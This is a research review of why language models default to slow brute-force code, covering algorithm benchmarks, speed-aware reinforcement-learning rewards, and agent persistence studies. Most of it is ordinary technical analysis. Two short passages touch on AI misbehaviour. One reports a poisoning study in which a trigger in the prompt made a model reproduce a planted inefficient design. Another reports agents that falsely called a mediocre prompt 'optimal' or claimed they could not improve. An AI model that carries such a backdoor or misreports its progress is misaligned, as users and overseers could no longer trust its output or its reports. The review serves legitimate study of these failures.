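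Qiu and colleagues conclude that these models struggled to design advanced algorithms. The samples show that the models rarely wrote the fast algorithm by default, which could also happen if they knew the algorithm but didn't choose it. Some of ChatGPT's samples were clearly faster than its typical program, since the ratio of efficiency to correctness roughly doubled between one attempt and 100. The models date from early 2024 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

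### Giving only the algorithm's name

An editorial explains how to solve one particular problem. The name of a standard algorithm is a much smaller hint, since the model then knows which algorithm to use but must still recall how it works. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) tested 15 mostly small models with this kind of hint on 77 well-known algorithms. Each task was posed in seven programming languages, and some of the graphs were given in several formats, for 599 problems in total.

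The models scored 45.5% on average. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B scored 88.0%, while CodeLlama 34B, an older and larger model, scored 12.9%. Changing only the graph's format, from a list of links to a matrix, could lower a model's score by more than 10 percentage points. The algorithm was the same, so a model that can implement it for one format may fail to do so for another.

Some failures had little to do with the algorithm. In one task, the program had to find every link whose removal would split a network. GPT-4o-mini's Java program found the right links but failed because it printed them unsorted. Some faulty programs probably passed, too, because each problem had only one test input.

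The test also doesn't measure time complexity, apart from a generous 30-second limit, and an algorithm's name doesn't always determine its time complexity. Maveli and colleagues timed ten models' versions of Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of links that connects a network. Four versions scaled well and six scaled less well, and both groups behaved like known implementations. Textbooks describe a simple version that scans all n points at every step and takes O(n²) time, and another that keeps the candidate links in a heap and takes O(m log n) time for m links. The heap version is faster when the network has few links. An experimenter who supplies the name "Prim" and gets slow code may therefore not have given the model enough information.

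Maveli and colleagues then gave 13 of the models more help, using two kinds of prompt. One included up to 20 lines of pseudocode, along with the data structures to use and the time complexity. The other included up to 80 lines of working code from GitHub.

| Prompt | All 599 problems | 219 hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 41.2% | 12.9% |
| Name and pseudocode | 40.6% | 15.8% |
| Name and code example | 40.9% | 16.9% |

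The extra help did not improve results on average. For these algorithms, giving the name was apparently enough to elicit whatever knowledge the models could use, and most of the remaining problems were with details. The strongest models benefited slightly from the code examples. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, while StarCoder2-15B fell from 13.7% to 8.7%. A model may need to be fairly capable to use someone else's code.

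The averages are hard to interpret for two reasons. GPT-4o-mini, which solved only 66.3% of the problems itself, wrote the pseudocode, so some of the hints may have been wrong. Also, according to the paper's main text, all 599 problems received a code example, but according to its appendix, only 431 did and the rest kept the original prompt. If the appendix is right, QwQ-32B gained closer to 7 points than 5 on the problems where it saw an example.

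The gains on the hardest problems may also overstate the effect of the hints. Maveli and colleagues selected these problems because the models did badly on them under the name-only prompt. Some of those low scores were partly bad luck, so almost any change to the prompt would probably have raised the average a little. A placebo prompt would show how much of the 3- or 4-point gain came from the content of the hints.

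In another experiment, Maveli and colleagues tried to improve implementation without supplying anything new. They trained gpt-oss-20B on 367 of its own correct programs and tested it on algorithms left out of the training. Its score rose from 90.1% to 94.1%, or six more problems out of 152. When they repeated the experiment with three random splits of the algorithms, the average gain was only 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.7, so the first result may have been mostly luck.

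### Abandoning a correct design

In AlgBench, Sun and colleagues also told each model which algorithm to use, so the lack of that instruction can't explain DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale's low score on methods such as dynamic programming. Eight leading models scored between 14% and 22% on dynamic programming over trees, where the answer at each point depends on the answers for the branches below it.

Sun and colleagues found that models often designed the right algorithm and then abandoned it. One task was to choose a group of contestants while tracking two running totals. The model set up a table indexed by how many contestants it had considered, how many it had chosen and the two totals, and began filling in the starting values. Then it wrote, "Wait, maybe there is a better solution", and started again with a different approach.

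They trace this to training that rewards models for exploring. To fill in a table, a model must write many brackets and numbers that it can predict almost with certainty. Training that favours less predictable text may make long predictable stretches unstable, so the model drifts towards a new idea. The evidence is a correlation between predictable text and nearby words such as "wait", which doesn't show that one causes the other.

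A simpler explanation may be that the models abandon a good algorithm when it takes too much writing to carry out. Sun and colleagues compare the model's final answer with the correct one, so the task is closer to carrying out an algorithm by hand than to writing a program. A table for 10 contestants, 5 places and totals up to 20 has more than 20,000 entries, and the models could write at most about 32,000 tokens, so it was sensible to look for another method. A program can build the same table in a few lines of code, so AlgBench may overstate how often models abandon a good algorithm when they write software.

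A correct design in a model's reasoning shows that the model recalled or derived the method, even if its final answer doesn't use it, so an experimenter who looks only at the answer would miss that knowledge. In this example, the model abandoned a correct solution because it thought a better one might exist, which suggests that asking a model for something better could have the same effect.

### Does naming a method show that a model knows it?

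A model that names a faster algorithm may be repeating a common association, with little ability to predict how well the algorithm would work on the problem at hand. Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) tested a version of this concern in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*. They ran four algorithms for *causal discovery* (working out from data which variables influence which others) 100 times each on 13 datasets. Eight language models then predicted a range for each of four accuracy measures, such as the share of reported links that are real.

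The predicted range contained the true average in 264 of 1,664 cases, or 15.9%. Ranges drawn at random did better, at 36.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model to beat the random ranges, at 39.4%, while GPT-5.2 scored 15.4%. Venkatesh and colleagues call this failure *algorithmic blindness* and argue that a model can describe an algorithm's assumptions correctly but still be unable to predict how it will perform.

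The comparison with random guessing sounds worse than it is. If both ends of a range are random numbers between 0 and 1, the range contains a true value μ with probability

2μ(1 − μ)

which is 50% for a value in the middle and averages one third. Random ranges do well because they are wide, a third of the scale on average. A model that predicts 0.70 to 0.85 gives a far more useful answer when it is right, but it will be right less often unless it knows something. The low scores therefore show overconfidence as much as ignorance.

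Venkatesh and colleagues answer that the models' ranges were already 8 to 27 times as wide as the true confidence intervals. But one of the three prompts asked for a range that would capture 95% of typical outcomes. The spread of 100 runs is √100 = 10 times as wide as the confidence interval for their average, so a range about ten times as wide would be correct for that prompt.

The prompts probably made the task harder too. Two of the three required the model to output only its numbers, although models with hidden reasoning could still reason before answering. There was no human comparison, and it isn't obvious that a specialist could predict these accuracies without running anything.

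Venkatesh and colleagues attribute Claude's better score to memorised results from published tests. Yet Claude did better on the four datasets they generated themselves (47%) than on the nine well-known ones (36%). It also gave ranges almost four times as wide for the generated datasets, which seems more likely than memory to explain the difference.

The worry is weaker for program speed, because time complexity is far easier to predict than the accuracy of a causal discovery algorithm. A loop's time complexity usually follows from counting its steps, while a causal discovery algorithm's accuracy depends on noise, sample size and how well the data fit its assumptions. A model could fail Venkatesh and colleagues' test and still know that a sliding window is faster than recomputing every sum.

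The study separates recalling a method from choosing it well, which requires some idea of how the method will behave on the inputs in question. A model that recommends repeated squaring for the 36th Fibonacci number knows the method but has misjudged when to use it. A fair test of the stronger claim, that a model can choose methods well, would have the model predict the running times of both programs at several input sizes and then compare its predictions with measured times.

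### Asking for a program that works on many inputs

Asking a model for a program instead of a single answer can also change the method it chooses. Working through one case may be enough to answer it, but a program that handles every case of the same kind needs a general method. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) compared the two requests in operations research, the study of problems such as how much stock to order. The prompts didn't name or suggest a method, so any algorithm in the response came from the model.

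At Baek's level 1, the model received one case with all its numbers and returned a solution for it. At level 2, it received only a description of the problem and the rough ranges of the numbers, and returned an algorithm for all cases. For choosing which products to offer, the level 1 solution was a single list of products. For ordering stock and scheduling work in queues, it was a short program that made decisions for that one case. The models could test their ideas by running Python, usually for up to an hour of computing time.

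GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, performed close to the best published method at both levels. Its average result was within 0.1% of that method's, or better, in all ten classes of problem. Asking for a reusable program therefore made little difference to the strongest model's results with an hour of computing available.

The difference appeared when Baek took away the ability to run code. In one set of six cases, a shop orders stock that arrives 5 to 10 periods later, and customers leave if the shelf is empty. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to solve each case separately, five of its six solutions were simple formulas, which led to costs 3.5% to 13% higher than the best established method. The single algorithm it wrote when asked to cover all such cases led to costs 2.4% to 3.8% lower than that method in every case.

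The reusable algorithm had an advantage because it could search for good settings after it received the actual numbers. The programs for single cases could also do some setup work when they started, but most didn't. The same model chose a weaker method on the same problem when the request covered only one case. That looks like a failure of selection, although the evidence is six level 1 requests and a single level 2 request.

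Baek also examined the stock-ordering algorithm that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote when it could run code. It orders

q = min{q_max, max(T − m − γ√v, 0)}

rounded to a whole number, where q_max is the largest order allowed and T is a target stock level. The algorithm estimates how much stock will be left just before the new order arrives, with m as the mean of that estimate and v as its variance. It finds good values of T and γ by simulation. With γ = 0, this is an existing method that none of the prompts mentioned and that the original comparison had left out. The extra term orders more when future stock is uncertain, and it lowered costs by a further 0.45% on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had evidently recalled a good method, or worked it out again, and made a small improvement.

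Part of this success may come from the published literature, as Baek acknowledges. The algorithms worked on new cases with different numbers, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers to the original cases. One product-choice test was easier than it looked, because all 628 of its cases shared a structure that makes the best answer easy to find.

Older models gained less from being asked for a reusable algorithm instead of a solution to a single case, and some did much worse. On one stock problem, GPT-5.1 (November 2025) came within 0.1% of the lowest possible cost when it solved a single case, but its reusable algorithm produced a solution to the same case that cost 79% more than the optimum. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) was 0.07% above the optimum with its single-case solution and 2.9% above it with its reusable algorithm.

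Even GPT-5.6 Sol did badly when the class of problems was too broad. Baek asked it for one scheduling algorithm to cover every network of up to 7 servers and 21 queues. It returned a general priority rule that cost 98% more than the optimum on a network with two servers and two queues. When the request described only that type of network, it returned a dynamic programming algorithm that solved the problem almost exactly. The narrower request didn't mention dynamic programming, but it described a problem small enough for the method to work.

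## Why brute force is the default

Models default to brute force only on some tasks. In Narula and colleagues' study, they often used it for substring search but rarely for rate limiters. A good explanation should therefore predict which tasks lead models to write slow code. Researchers have proposed five causes, and several papers state a cause without testing it. The best causal evidence comes from experiments that change what a model's training rewards.

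### Simple code is common in training data

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code. If most programs for a task in that collection use nested loops, nested loops become the most likely continuation for that task. The collection may also include a textbook that describes a faster method. The model may use this method only when asked about faster methods, possibly because that question resembles the textbook and the task alone resembles ordinary code.

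There is little direct evidence that inefficient training code causes models to write inefficient code. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in generated code, found four papers that relate the two. One introduced the benchmark EffiBench, on which programs by the most efficient open model took 2.59 times as long as the reference solutions on average. It suggests that the cause is a shortage of optimal solutions in training data, but slow output alone doesn't show this. In another paper, a deliberately inefficient hardware design was planted in the training data, and the model reproduced it when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A model can evidently copy inefficient code it was trained on, but this experiment doesn't show how much inefficiency it picks up from ordinary code.

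The review's best evidence is Mercury, which trained models on pairs of fast and slow solutions to the same problem. Larger models benefited more consistently than smaller ones. The larger models may have already known more of the fast methods, or they may just learn better from such pairs.

Training on more code doesn't necessarily help, because the extra code may contain the same mix of fast and slow programs. On *DSEffi-Bench*, open models that specialise in code averaged 50.2% on efficiency, compared with 64.3% for open general-purpose models, though the two groups may differ in other ways, such as size. The most efficient model also varied by software library, which would be expected if each model had seen good code for only some libraries.

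Contest problems are a useful check on the training-data explanation because their accepted solutions are mostly fast; in the collection behind BigO(Bench), 58% run in constant or linear time. If models copy what is common for a type of task, they should favour fast methods here, and they do. Chambon and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt required a slower complexity class. This fits the explanation and counts against a general habit of brute force.

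After Llama 3.1 70B was fine-tuned on 20,000 human solutions, with ten examples for each complexity class of each problem, the share of problems for which it could write a correct program in every required class fell from 3.1% to 1.2%. Its success rate at solving the problems at all also fell, from 29.6% to 23.2%, so the training may simply have damaged the model.

A stronger test would be to count how often each method appears in the training data for a set of tasks, and compare that with how often the model uses each method by default. If the two were unrelated, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

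### Training rewards passing tests

Developers usually train coding models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, software runs them against tests, and programs that pass earn a reward. In a common version, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model writes several programs for the same task. Training then makes programs with above-average rewards more likely and programs with below-average rewards less likely.

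Suppose a model writes eight programs. Four are wrong, three are correct but slow, and one is correct and as fast as an expert's. If the reward depends only on correctness, each correct program gets 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The average is 0.5, so all four correct programs score 0.5 above it and training reinforces them equally. Three of those four are slow, so most of the reinforcement goes to slow code.

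Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, added speed to the reward. They first measure how much of the gap between an unoptimised baseline and an expert's program the model has closed:

g = (T_b − T) / (T_b − T_r), limited to between 0 and 1

where T is the program's running time, T_b the baseline's and T_r the expert's. A correct program earns g, plus 0.16 if it beats the baseline and another 0.10 if it matches the expert. Every correct program gets at least 0.15, and a program that runs but gives a wrong answer gets 0.10. In the example above, the wrong programs now earn 0.10, the slow ones 0.15 and the fast one 1.26, for an average of 0.26. The slow correct programs are below average, so training makes them less likely.

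Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, on 1,413 tasks in six programming languages. They then tested it on 306 tasks of different kinds.

| Reward used in training | Correct programs | Share of correct programs no faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.1% | 26.5% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 36.6% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 16.4% |
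| Correctness and speed | 54.6% | 15.0% |

After training on correctness alone, 56 of the model's 153 correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 25 of 167 when the reward also included speed. That difference is much too large to be sampling noise, although each figure comes from a single training run. The evidence that correctness training made the original model's code slower is less clear. The share of correct programs no faster than the baseline rose from 26.5% to 36.6%, but this could easily be chance, since the original model wrote only 34 correct programs. The trained model also solved many more tasks, and the additional ones may have been harder to speed up.

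Rewarding a model for fast code also requires tests that show which programs are faster. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepMind's collection of contest problems. On the training problems, the original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and 95% took less than 0.145 seconds. When times are this short, small disturbances on the machine can hide the difference between a fast program and a slow one. The original tests separated correct human solutions well by speed on at most 3.8% of problems, compared with 48.2% for the larger tests that the researchers generated.

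They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, with several combinations of tests and rewards. For the last two columns, a program had to be correct and rank among the fastest 50% or 30% of human solutions to the same problem.

| Reward and tests | Correct | Faster 50% | Faster 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness, larger tests added | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
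| Running time, original tests | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| Running time, larger tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Rank among human solutions, larger tests | about 47% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

Changing only the tests or only the reward made little difference. Even a simple reward for running time on the larger tests raised the middle column by less than four points. The large gain came from rewarding programs that ranked in the top 30% against human solutions. Training also used a version of GRPO adapted to cope with noisy timings, which may account for some of the improvement.

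Larger models improved too. The share of programs that were correct and in the faster half rose from 21.1% to 39.6% for Qwen 2.5 32B, and from 30.7% to 50.4% for CWM 32B, a coding model from Meta. But much of this improvement may not come from better algorithms. CWM 32B improved the complexity class 13% of the time by the researchers' count, compared with 22% for the fastest human submissions.

In both studies, adding speed to the reward made the programs faster, so the reward can affect speed. But this doesn't show that the usual reward caused the slow code. A model might write slow code because of its training data and continue because nothing in later training discourages it.

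The same argument applies to written reasoning, where a reward for the final answer does not depend on how many steps the model took. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) trained small Llama models to write proofs, using rewards for correctness, for fewer steps, or for following an efficient search procedure. No reward was best for both accuracy and efficiency.

### Did training teach the fast methods?

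If a model's code becomes much faster after a little training, the model probably had the faster methods already. A few hundred examples can change which of its existing methods a model uses, but they can't teach it dozens of algorithms, especially ones that don't appear in the examples. This inference doesn't hold after long training, because the model could have learned the methods during that training.

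All of the successful experiments used substantial training. Jing and colleagues' model went through 1,413 tasks five times and wrote eight programs per task each time, for a total of about 56,000 graded programs. Chambon and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on roughly 48 programs per step, or about 480,000 programs, and covered their 1,000 training problems about 30 times.

This kind of training supplies no algorithms. The reward is only a number, and the model wrote every program that earned one, so the first fast program for each task must have come from the model. But small improvements can build on each other over thousands of steps until the model writes programs it would almost never have produced at the start. Early in one run with Qwen 2.5 7B, the model could learn nothing from 40 to 50% of the groups because every program in the group earned the same reward, usually for failing.

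Chambon and colleagues argue that their models did learn something new. After correctness training, at least one of ten programs was correct and in the faster half on 41.1% of problems. After training with the ranking reward, the share was 56.1%. They reason that the best of ten shouldn't have improved if the model had only become more consistent at producing its best existing solutions.

Ten attempts are too few to show that a model doesn't know a fast method. If the model uses the method in 1% of its programs, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If training raises that share to 10%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though the model already knew the method before training. Sampling the original model several hundred times per problem would be a better check.

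The correctness-trained model's results are also some evidence of unused ability. With one attempt per problem, it wrote a program that was correct and in the faster half only 18.0% of the time, but with ten attempts it wrote at least one such program on 41.1% of problems. Some of this difference comes from bugs that vary between attempts, not from failing to choose the faster method.

*Afterburner* reports the largest before-and-after change but is the hardest to interpret. Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to improve programs over several rounds, using measured running times as feedback. The original model solved 28.0% of the test problems and scored 12.4 for speed, measured as the average percentage of human solutions a program beats. After GRPO training and ten rounds of improvement, it solved 61.7% and scored 45.2. If the speed score counts failed programs as zero, the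 average correct program went from beating 44% of human solutions to beating 73%.

These gains come from both training and repeated feedback. In a test after four rounds, the trained model solved 54.2% of the problems and scored 32.2 on speed without seeing its earlier program, so training must account for a good part of the improvement. But before the reinforcement learning, Du and colleagues had also trained the model on 2,071 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, to teach it the response format. Those responses also contained solutions, so some of the methods may have come from Gemini.

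The training also raised the share of programs faster than every human solution from 0.7% to 8.0%, and the share slower than every human solution from 0.3% to 7.3%.

A gain that carried over to unrelated tasks would be better evidence of latent knowledge. On a benchmark that shared no tasks with the training set, code from Jing and colleagues' model ran only 3.9% faster than the original model's code on the problems both solved. The model seems to have learned mostly how to speed up the kinds of programs it trained on, and much less of a general tendency to write fast code.

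### The prompt doesn't say how large the input is

Suppose a user asks for a function that checks whether a list contains duplicates. The simplest program compares every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For 100 numbers that is 4,950 comparisons, or about a quarter of a millisecond at 50 nanoseconds each. For 100,000 numbers it is about 5 billion, or more than four minutes. If the prompt doesn't include the list's length, the model has to guess it.

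One objection to calling slow default code a failure is that brute force is often good engineering. It is short, easy to check and fast enough for small inputs, while a cleverer program may contain a bug that nobody notices. For example, GPT-5 wrote matrix programs for small Fibonacci numbers that failed.

Whether the objection holds depends on the costs. Let q be the chance that the program will meet a large input, L the loss if it is then too slow, r the extra chance of a bug in the faster program and B the loss from that bug. The faster program is the better choice when

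q·L > r·B

If a slow run and a bug are equally bad, a 5% chance of a large input justifies the faster method as long as it adds less than a 5% chance of a bug. For the duplicates task, the faster method adds almost no chance of a bug. The program keeps the numbers it has seen in a set and checks each new one against it, which takes about as many lines as comparing every pair. Brute force is easier to defend when the faster method needs a complicated data structure.

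The objection also can't explain why models write slow programs when the prompt gives the input size. Zhang and Kothari's experiment included the input size in its prompts, yet most models' programs timed out less often when the prompt also asked for better time complexity.

Guesses about input size may matter more with stronger models. In Baek's scheduling problems, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a more thorough method when the description covered only a small network. A fair test would change only the stated input size, for example from "up to 50 numbers" to "up to 10 million numbers". If a model used brute force equally often in both cases, uncertainty about the input size couldn't be the reason.

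### The model reuses a familiar method

A model may recognise a task as similar to one it has seen and reuse the usual solution without checking whether it fits. Unlike with the first cause, that solution may be fast in its original setting and become slow or wrong only when the task changes. However, most of GPT-5.4's failed programs on AlgoBench's altered contest problems didn't reuse the original algorithm, so reusing a familiar solution can't explain most of its failures there.

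In *MetaMuse* (2025), researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 for new caching algorithms, which decide what to remove when a computer's fast storage is full. The answers clustered around well-known rules, such as removing the item that has gone unused the longest. The paper calls this availability bias and assumes that it comes from training that favours the most likely words.

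*FrontierCS* (2025) describes a model that based its method on the required output format. The task was to pack many shapes made of unit squares into the smallest possible rectangle and output a list of how to move and rotate each shape. GPT-5 Thinking often also used this list to track the shapes during its search. The list takes little memory, but it makes overlaps and free space hard to find, and finding them matters far more in this task than saving memory. After a small change to the prompt, the model wrote an efficient search in nearly 80% of its attempts and scored above the previous best solutions.

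The model could clearly implement an efficient search, so its first choice of data structure was what limited it. It is less certain that the model would have found a better one by itself, because even a few words about how to represent the shapes would be a hint.

This cause may matter less as models improve. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimisation problems, stronger models seemed to adapt their methods more flexibly to each problem, but they were still often slow. The models tested came within 1% of the reference solution from Gurobi, a specialised solver, in the same time or less on only 4 to 39% of the large cases, depending on the model.

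### The model puts in less effort on hard problems

Finding a better algorithm takes reasoning, and a model might stop reasoning early and write the obvious program instead. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a task without programming. Each prompt contained a string of symbols and a grammar, which is a list of rules for building strings, and the model had to decide whether the rules could produce that string.

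Standard algorithms for this task take time proportional to G·ℓ³, where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string. A string of 50 symbols therefore takes about 1,000 times as much work as a string of 5. The amount of reasoning should grow quickly with length, but in the five OpenAI models that the study tracked, all from spring 2025, it peaked at around a tenth of the allowed length and then fell. Accuracy also fell. The best model, o3, averaged 70.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and every model was close to guessing on the largest grammars.

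Petty and colleagues could read the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models, and had GPT-5 sort the responses into those that tried to apply the rules and those that relied on superficial clues, such as the length of the string. As the strings got longer, the models moved from applying the rules to guessing. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers inferred the same change in these two models from the falling amount of reasoning.

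Misunderstanding the task doesn't seem to be the reason, because the models often described a valid method and used it on short strings. Petty and colleagues also trained two small Gemma 3 models on examples with the correct answers, but this gave no significant improvement.

This result is weak evidence about brute force in code. A model in RELIC has to carry out every step itself, so the thorough method takes much more work than guessing. When a model writes a program, brute force takes it little effort, and the computer does the extra work when the program runs. The two cases are alike only if finding a fast algorithm takes more reasoning than writing a slow one.

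The training study by Chambon and colleagues provides some evidence against low effort as the explanation for slow programs. Models trained for speed wrote much faster programs than models trained only for correctness, but with about as much reasoning. Both kinds reasoned for longer on hard problems, using about 16,000 tokens compared with 9,000 on easy ones. Low effort may still explain some slow programs.

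### Stating the right rule and not following it

All five causes depend on a model being able to know a better method and still not use it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this directly in a simple game. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from several buttons. Each button gives random rewards with a different average, which the model doesn't know. To do well, the model has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press the one that has given the best rewards so far.

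A standard rule called *upper confidence bound* (UCB) handles this by giving each button a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for buttons with few presses. The player always presses the button with the highest score.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open-weight model from 2024, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of cases. Even when it did, it usually pressed the best button among those it had already tried (58%) and much less often the one it had just identified (21%). The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, but the pattern is the same.

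This is a clearer example of failed selection than most programming examples. A model that describes a fast algorithm and then writes a slow one may be avoiding a difficult implementation, whereas here the model only had to name a different button to follow the rule.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 with reinforcement learning on the game's rewards. After training, both models came closer to the reward from perfect play, and the 2B model tried 12% more of the buttons. The researchers conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but these results measure how well the smaller models played, not how often they followed a rule they had stated. The training was also long, at 30,000 updates, so the models may have learned to play better as well as to use what they already knew.

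Changing the reward again made a large difference, as an extra point for each untried button raised the share of buttons the model tried from 50% to 70%. Model size had a more mixed effect. When one button appeared many times in the history, the 2B model pressed it again 96% of the time and the 27B model only 14%. But the larger model still tended to press the best button it had already tried instead of trying new ones.

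## Long tasks: telling an agent that a better solution exists

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, running code, reading the results and deciding what to try next, sometimes for days. It has to decide when to stop looking for a better method, and if it stops too early, it can miss one it could have found. One remedy is to tell the agent that a better solution exists, without saying what it is (an *existence statement*). The single-prompt requests for speed described earlier only suggested that one might exist.

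A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose an agent starts by giving probability p to the existence of a better solution, and each attempt would find that solution with probability h if it exists. After k failed attempts, the probability that it exists has fallen to

p(1 − h)ᵏ / (p(1 − h)ᵏ + 1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and h = 0.05, the probability that a better solution exists falls to 26% after 20 failures and 4% after 60, so it is sensible for the agent to stop at that point. If the agent fully believes a statement that a better solution exists, p is 1 and the probability stays at 1 however many attempts fail. A request to try harder gives the agent no reason to change p.

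### Learning what a hidden judge likes

The best controlled evidence comes from Fulcrum Research's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (2026), in which an agent writes a prompt to make another model write poems that a judge will score highly. The judge, also a language model, scores each poem against a list of stylistic features based on a poet such as Milton. The agent never sees the list. It submits a prompt, chooses how many poems to have scored, and studies the scores. Each scored poem uses one *label* from a budget of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. When the agent decides it is done, it submits a final prompt, which Fulcrum tests on new topics.

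Some judges are harder to please than others, so Fulcrum rescales the results:

score = (S − S₀) / (S_R − S₀)

where S is the judge's average mark for the agent's final prompt, S₀ is the average with no guidance, and S_R is the average when the poems come from a prompt informed by the hidden list. A score of 0 means the agent learned nothing useful, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had read the list. Scores above 1 are possible.

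Agents left much of their label budget unspent. With larger budgets, they used more labels but a smaller share of the total. Claude Fable 5 beat the other models on small budgets, but the largest budget didn't improve its score, which ended up about the same as that of the older Claude Opus 4.6.

A second study, Fulcrum's *Agents are under-elicited* (2026), splits an agent's performance into efficiency (how much its score rises per label) and persistence (how much of the budget it uses before stopping). In most runs Opus 4.6 was both the agent and the judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems.

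Fulcrum's existence statement told the agent that it could learn the task from the scores, that some prompt would earn a nearly perfect mark of around 9, and that a prompt scoring around 4 was far from the best. With this statement and a budget of 1,000 labels, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.133 to 0.412, meaning it closed 41% of the gap between an unguided prompt and an informed one instead of 13%.

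The statement doesn't mention any feature of a good poem, so GPT-5.5 must have found the extra features itself. But the statement includes marks as well as the fact that a better prompt exists. Telling an agent with a mark of 4 that 9 is possible also indicates that it is missing something large and that small changes of wording probably won't be enough. Testing a version without the marks would show how much of the gain came from them.

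By the calculation above, agents that believe the statement should search for longer. Fulcrum gave Opus 4.6 the existence statement along with some general advice on running experiments. With a budget of 10,000, the model used fewer labels than it did by default, but it wrote about 1.3 times as many *tokens* (words or parts of words) and got a higher score. It had apparently spent more thought on each result. In Fulcrum's terms, the prompt raised efficiency and left persistence about the same.

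### "Work harder" and fresh agents

Fulcrum tried to make agents more persistent by changing the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and responds to its actions. The table describes four versions and their results with 10,000 labels.

| Scaffold | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work harder | After each submission, a message tells the agent to keep improving | Agents stopped experimenting with over half their labels left, on average |
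| Submission gate | The agent can finish only after spending 95% of its labels | Agents spent the labels, but many went on retesting old prompts |
| Handoff | After each submission, a fresh agent takes over with a summary and all the data | More labels used and among the highest scores |
| Compaction | The software shortens the agent's history every 40,000 tokens | More labels used and among the highest scores |

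Telling agents to work harder mostly failed. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent wrote that it had run out of ideas or could not improve further, then kept replying without using any more labels. One run ended with a mark of 4.1. Another agent called its prompt "the optimal solution" when its mark was 5.6 to 5.9.

Fulcrum's main comparison of scaffolds also gave agents the existence statement. If these runs were part of it, the agents had read that a mark of around 9 was possible before they declared much lower marks optimal. That would not fit an agent that simply sets p to 1. The statement may lose influence as the agent's history fills with failed experiments. This might also explain why handoffs helped, since each fresh agent starts with the statement and a short summary.

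With a budget of 10,000, combining the prompt with handoffs raised the final score from 0.47 to 0.85 and the number of labels used from 2,600 to 9,800. The extra labels probably explain a good part of the improvement, so the increase in score doesn't measure the effect of the existence statement.

At smaller budgets, agents already used most of their labels, which makes the effect of a fresh start easier to see. Fulcrum gave each agent 200 of the 1,000 labels and replaced it with a fresh agent when those ran out. Scores rose even though the total number of labels used hardly changed, but the agents wrote about 2.4 times as many tokens. Per token, they improved no faster than agents without handoffs, but they kept improving for longer. Handoffs therefore seem to help mainly by getting agents to do more thinking.

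Fulcrum also tested a long, generic instruction to really try, and found no improvement. Together with the "work harder" runs, this suggests that encouragement alone does little, and that the existence statement helps because the agent learns that a high score is possible.

Unlike in textbook algorithm problems, the agent has to discover by experiment what a hidden judge scores highly, because no published method describes it. A model that writes a quadratic-time program often saw the faster algorithm in training. An existence statement might therefore work better for algorithms, because the model only has to recall the method. Or it might add little, if a plain question about faster methods is already enough. Fulcrum's experiment can't show which is true.

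### From "impossible" to a faster attack on AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the best-known case of encouraging an agent during a long task. AES is the most widely used standard for encrypting data with a shared key. One version, AES-128, scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weakened versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. An Anthropic researcher built a scaffold that let Claude Mythos Preview propose and test ideas, and asked the model to improve on the best published attack.

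The first runs found nothing. Claude described AES as the most-studied cipher of its kind and wrote that "there's nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve" and therefore need a lot of prompting. In response, Claude rewrote its scaffold to ask for genuinely new ideas, and soon had some that helped attack six rounds of AES.

The researcher then asked why it wasn't working on seven. Over the next three days, Claude received only three more substantive messages:

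- A few hours in, it was still looking for simple attacks, and the researcher wrote that the goal was to find new ones, as a top researcher would.
- The next morning, it wanted to switch to a different cipher, and the researcher refused.
- That night, the researcher repeated that the aim was hard findings and not "low hanging fruit".

Claude found the central idea three days later and refined it over the next few days. By then it had written a billion tokens, which cost about $100,000. The finished method is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how one measures the running time. It still requires far too much computation to carry out, and it doesn't break the full cipher.

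None of the researcher's messages contained cryptography, so the technical ideas came from Claude and the published work it built on. But the instructions in the scaffold did steer the search in a particular direction. Anthropic (2026) also released an account of Claude's reasoning in the session that produced the key idea. In its brief for that session, the agent was described as an "inventor" and asked for a new family of attacks. Claude may have written this brief itself when it rewrote the scaffold.

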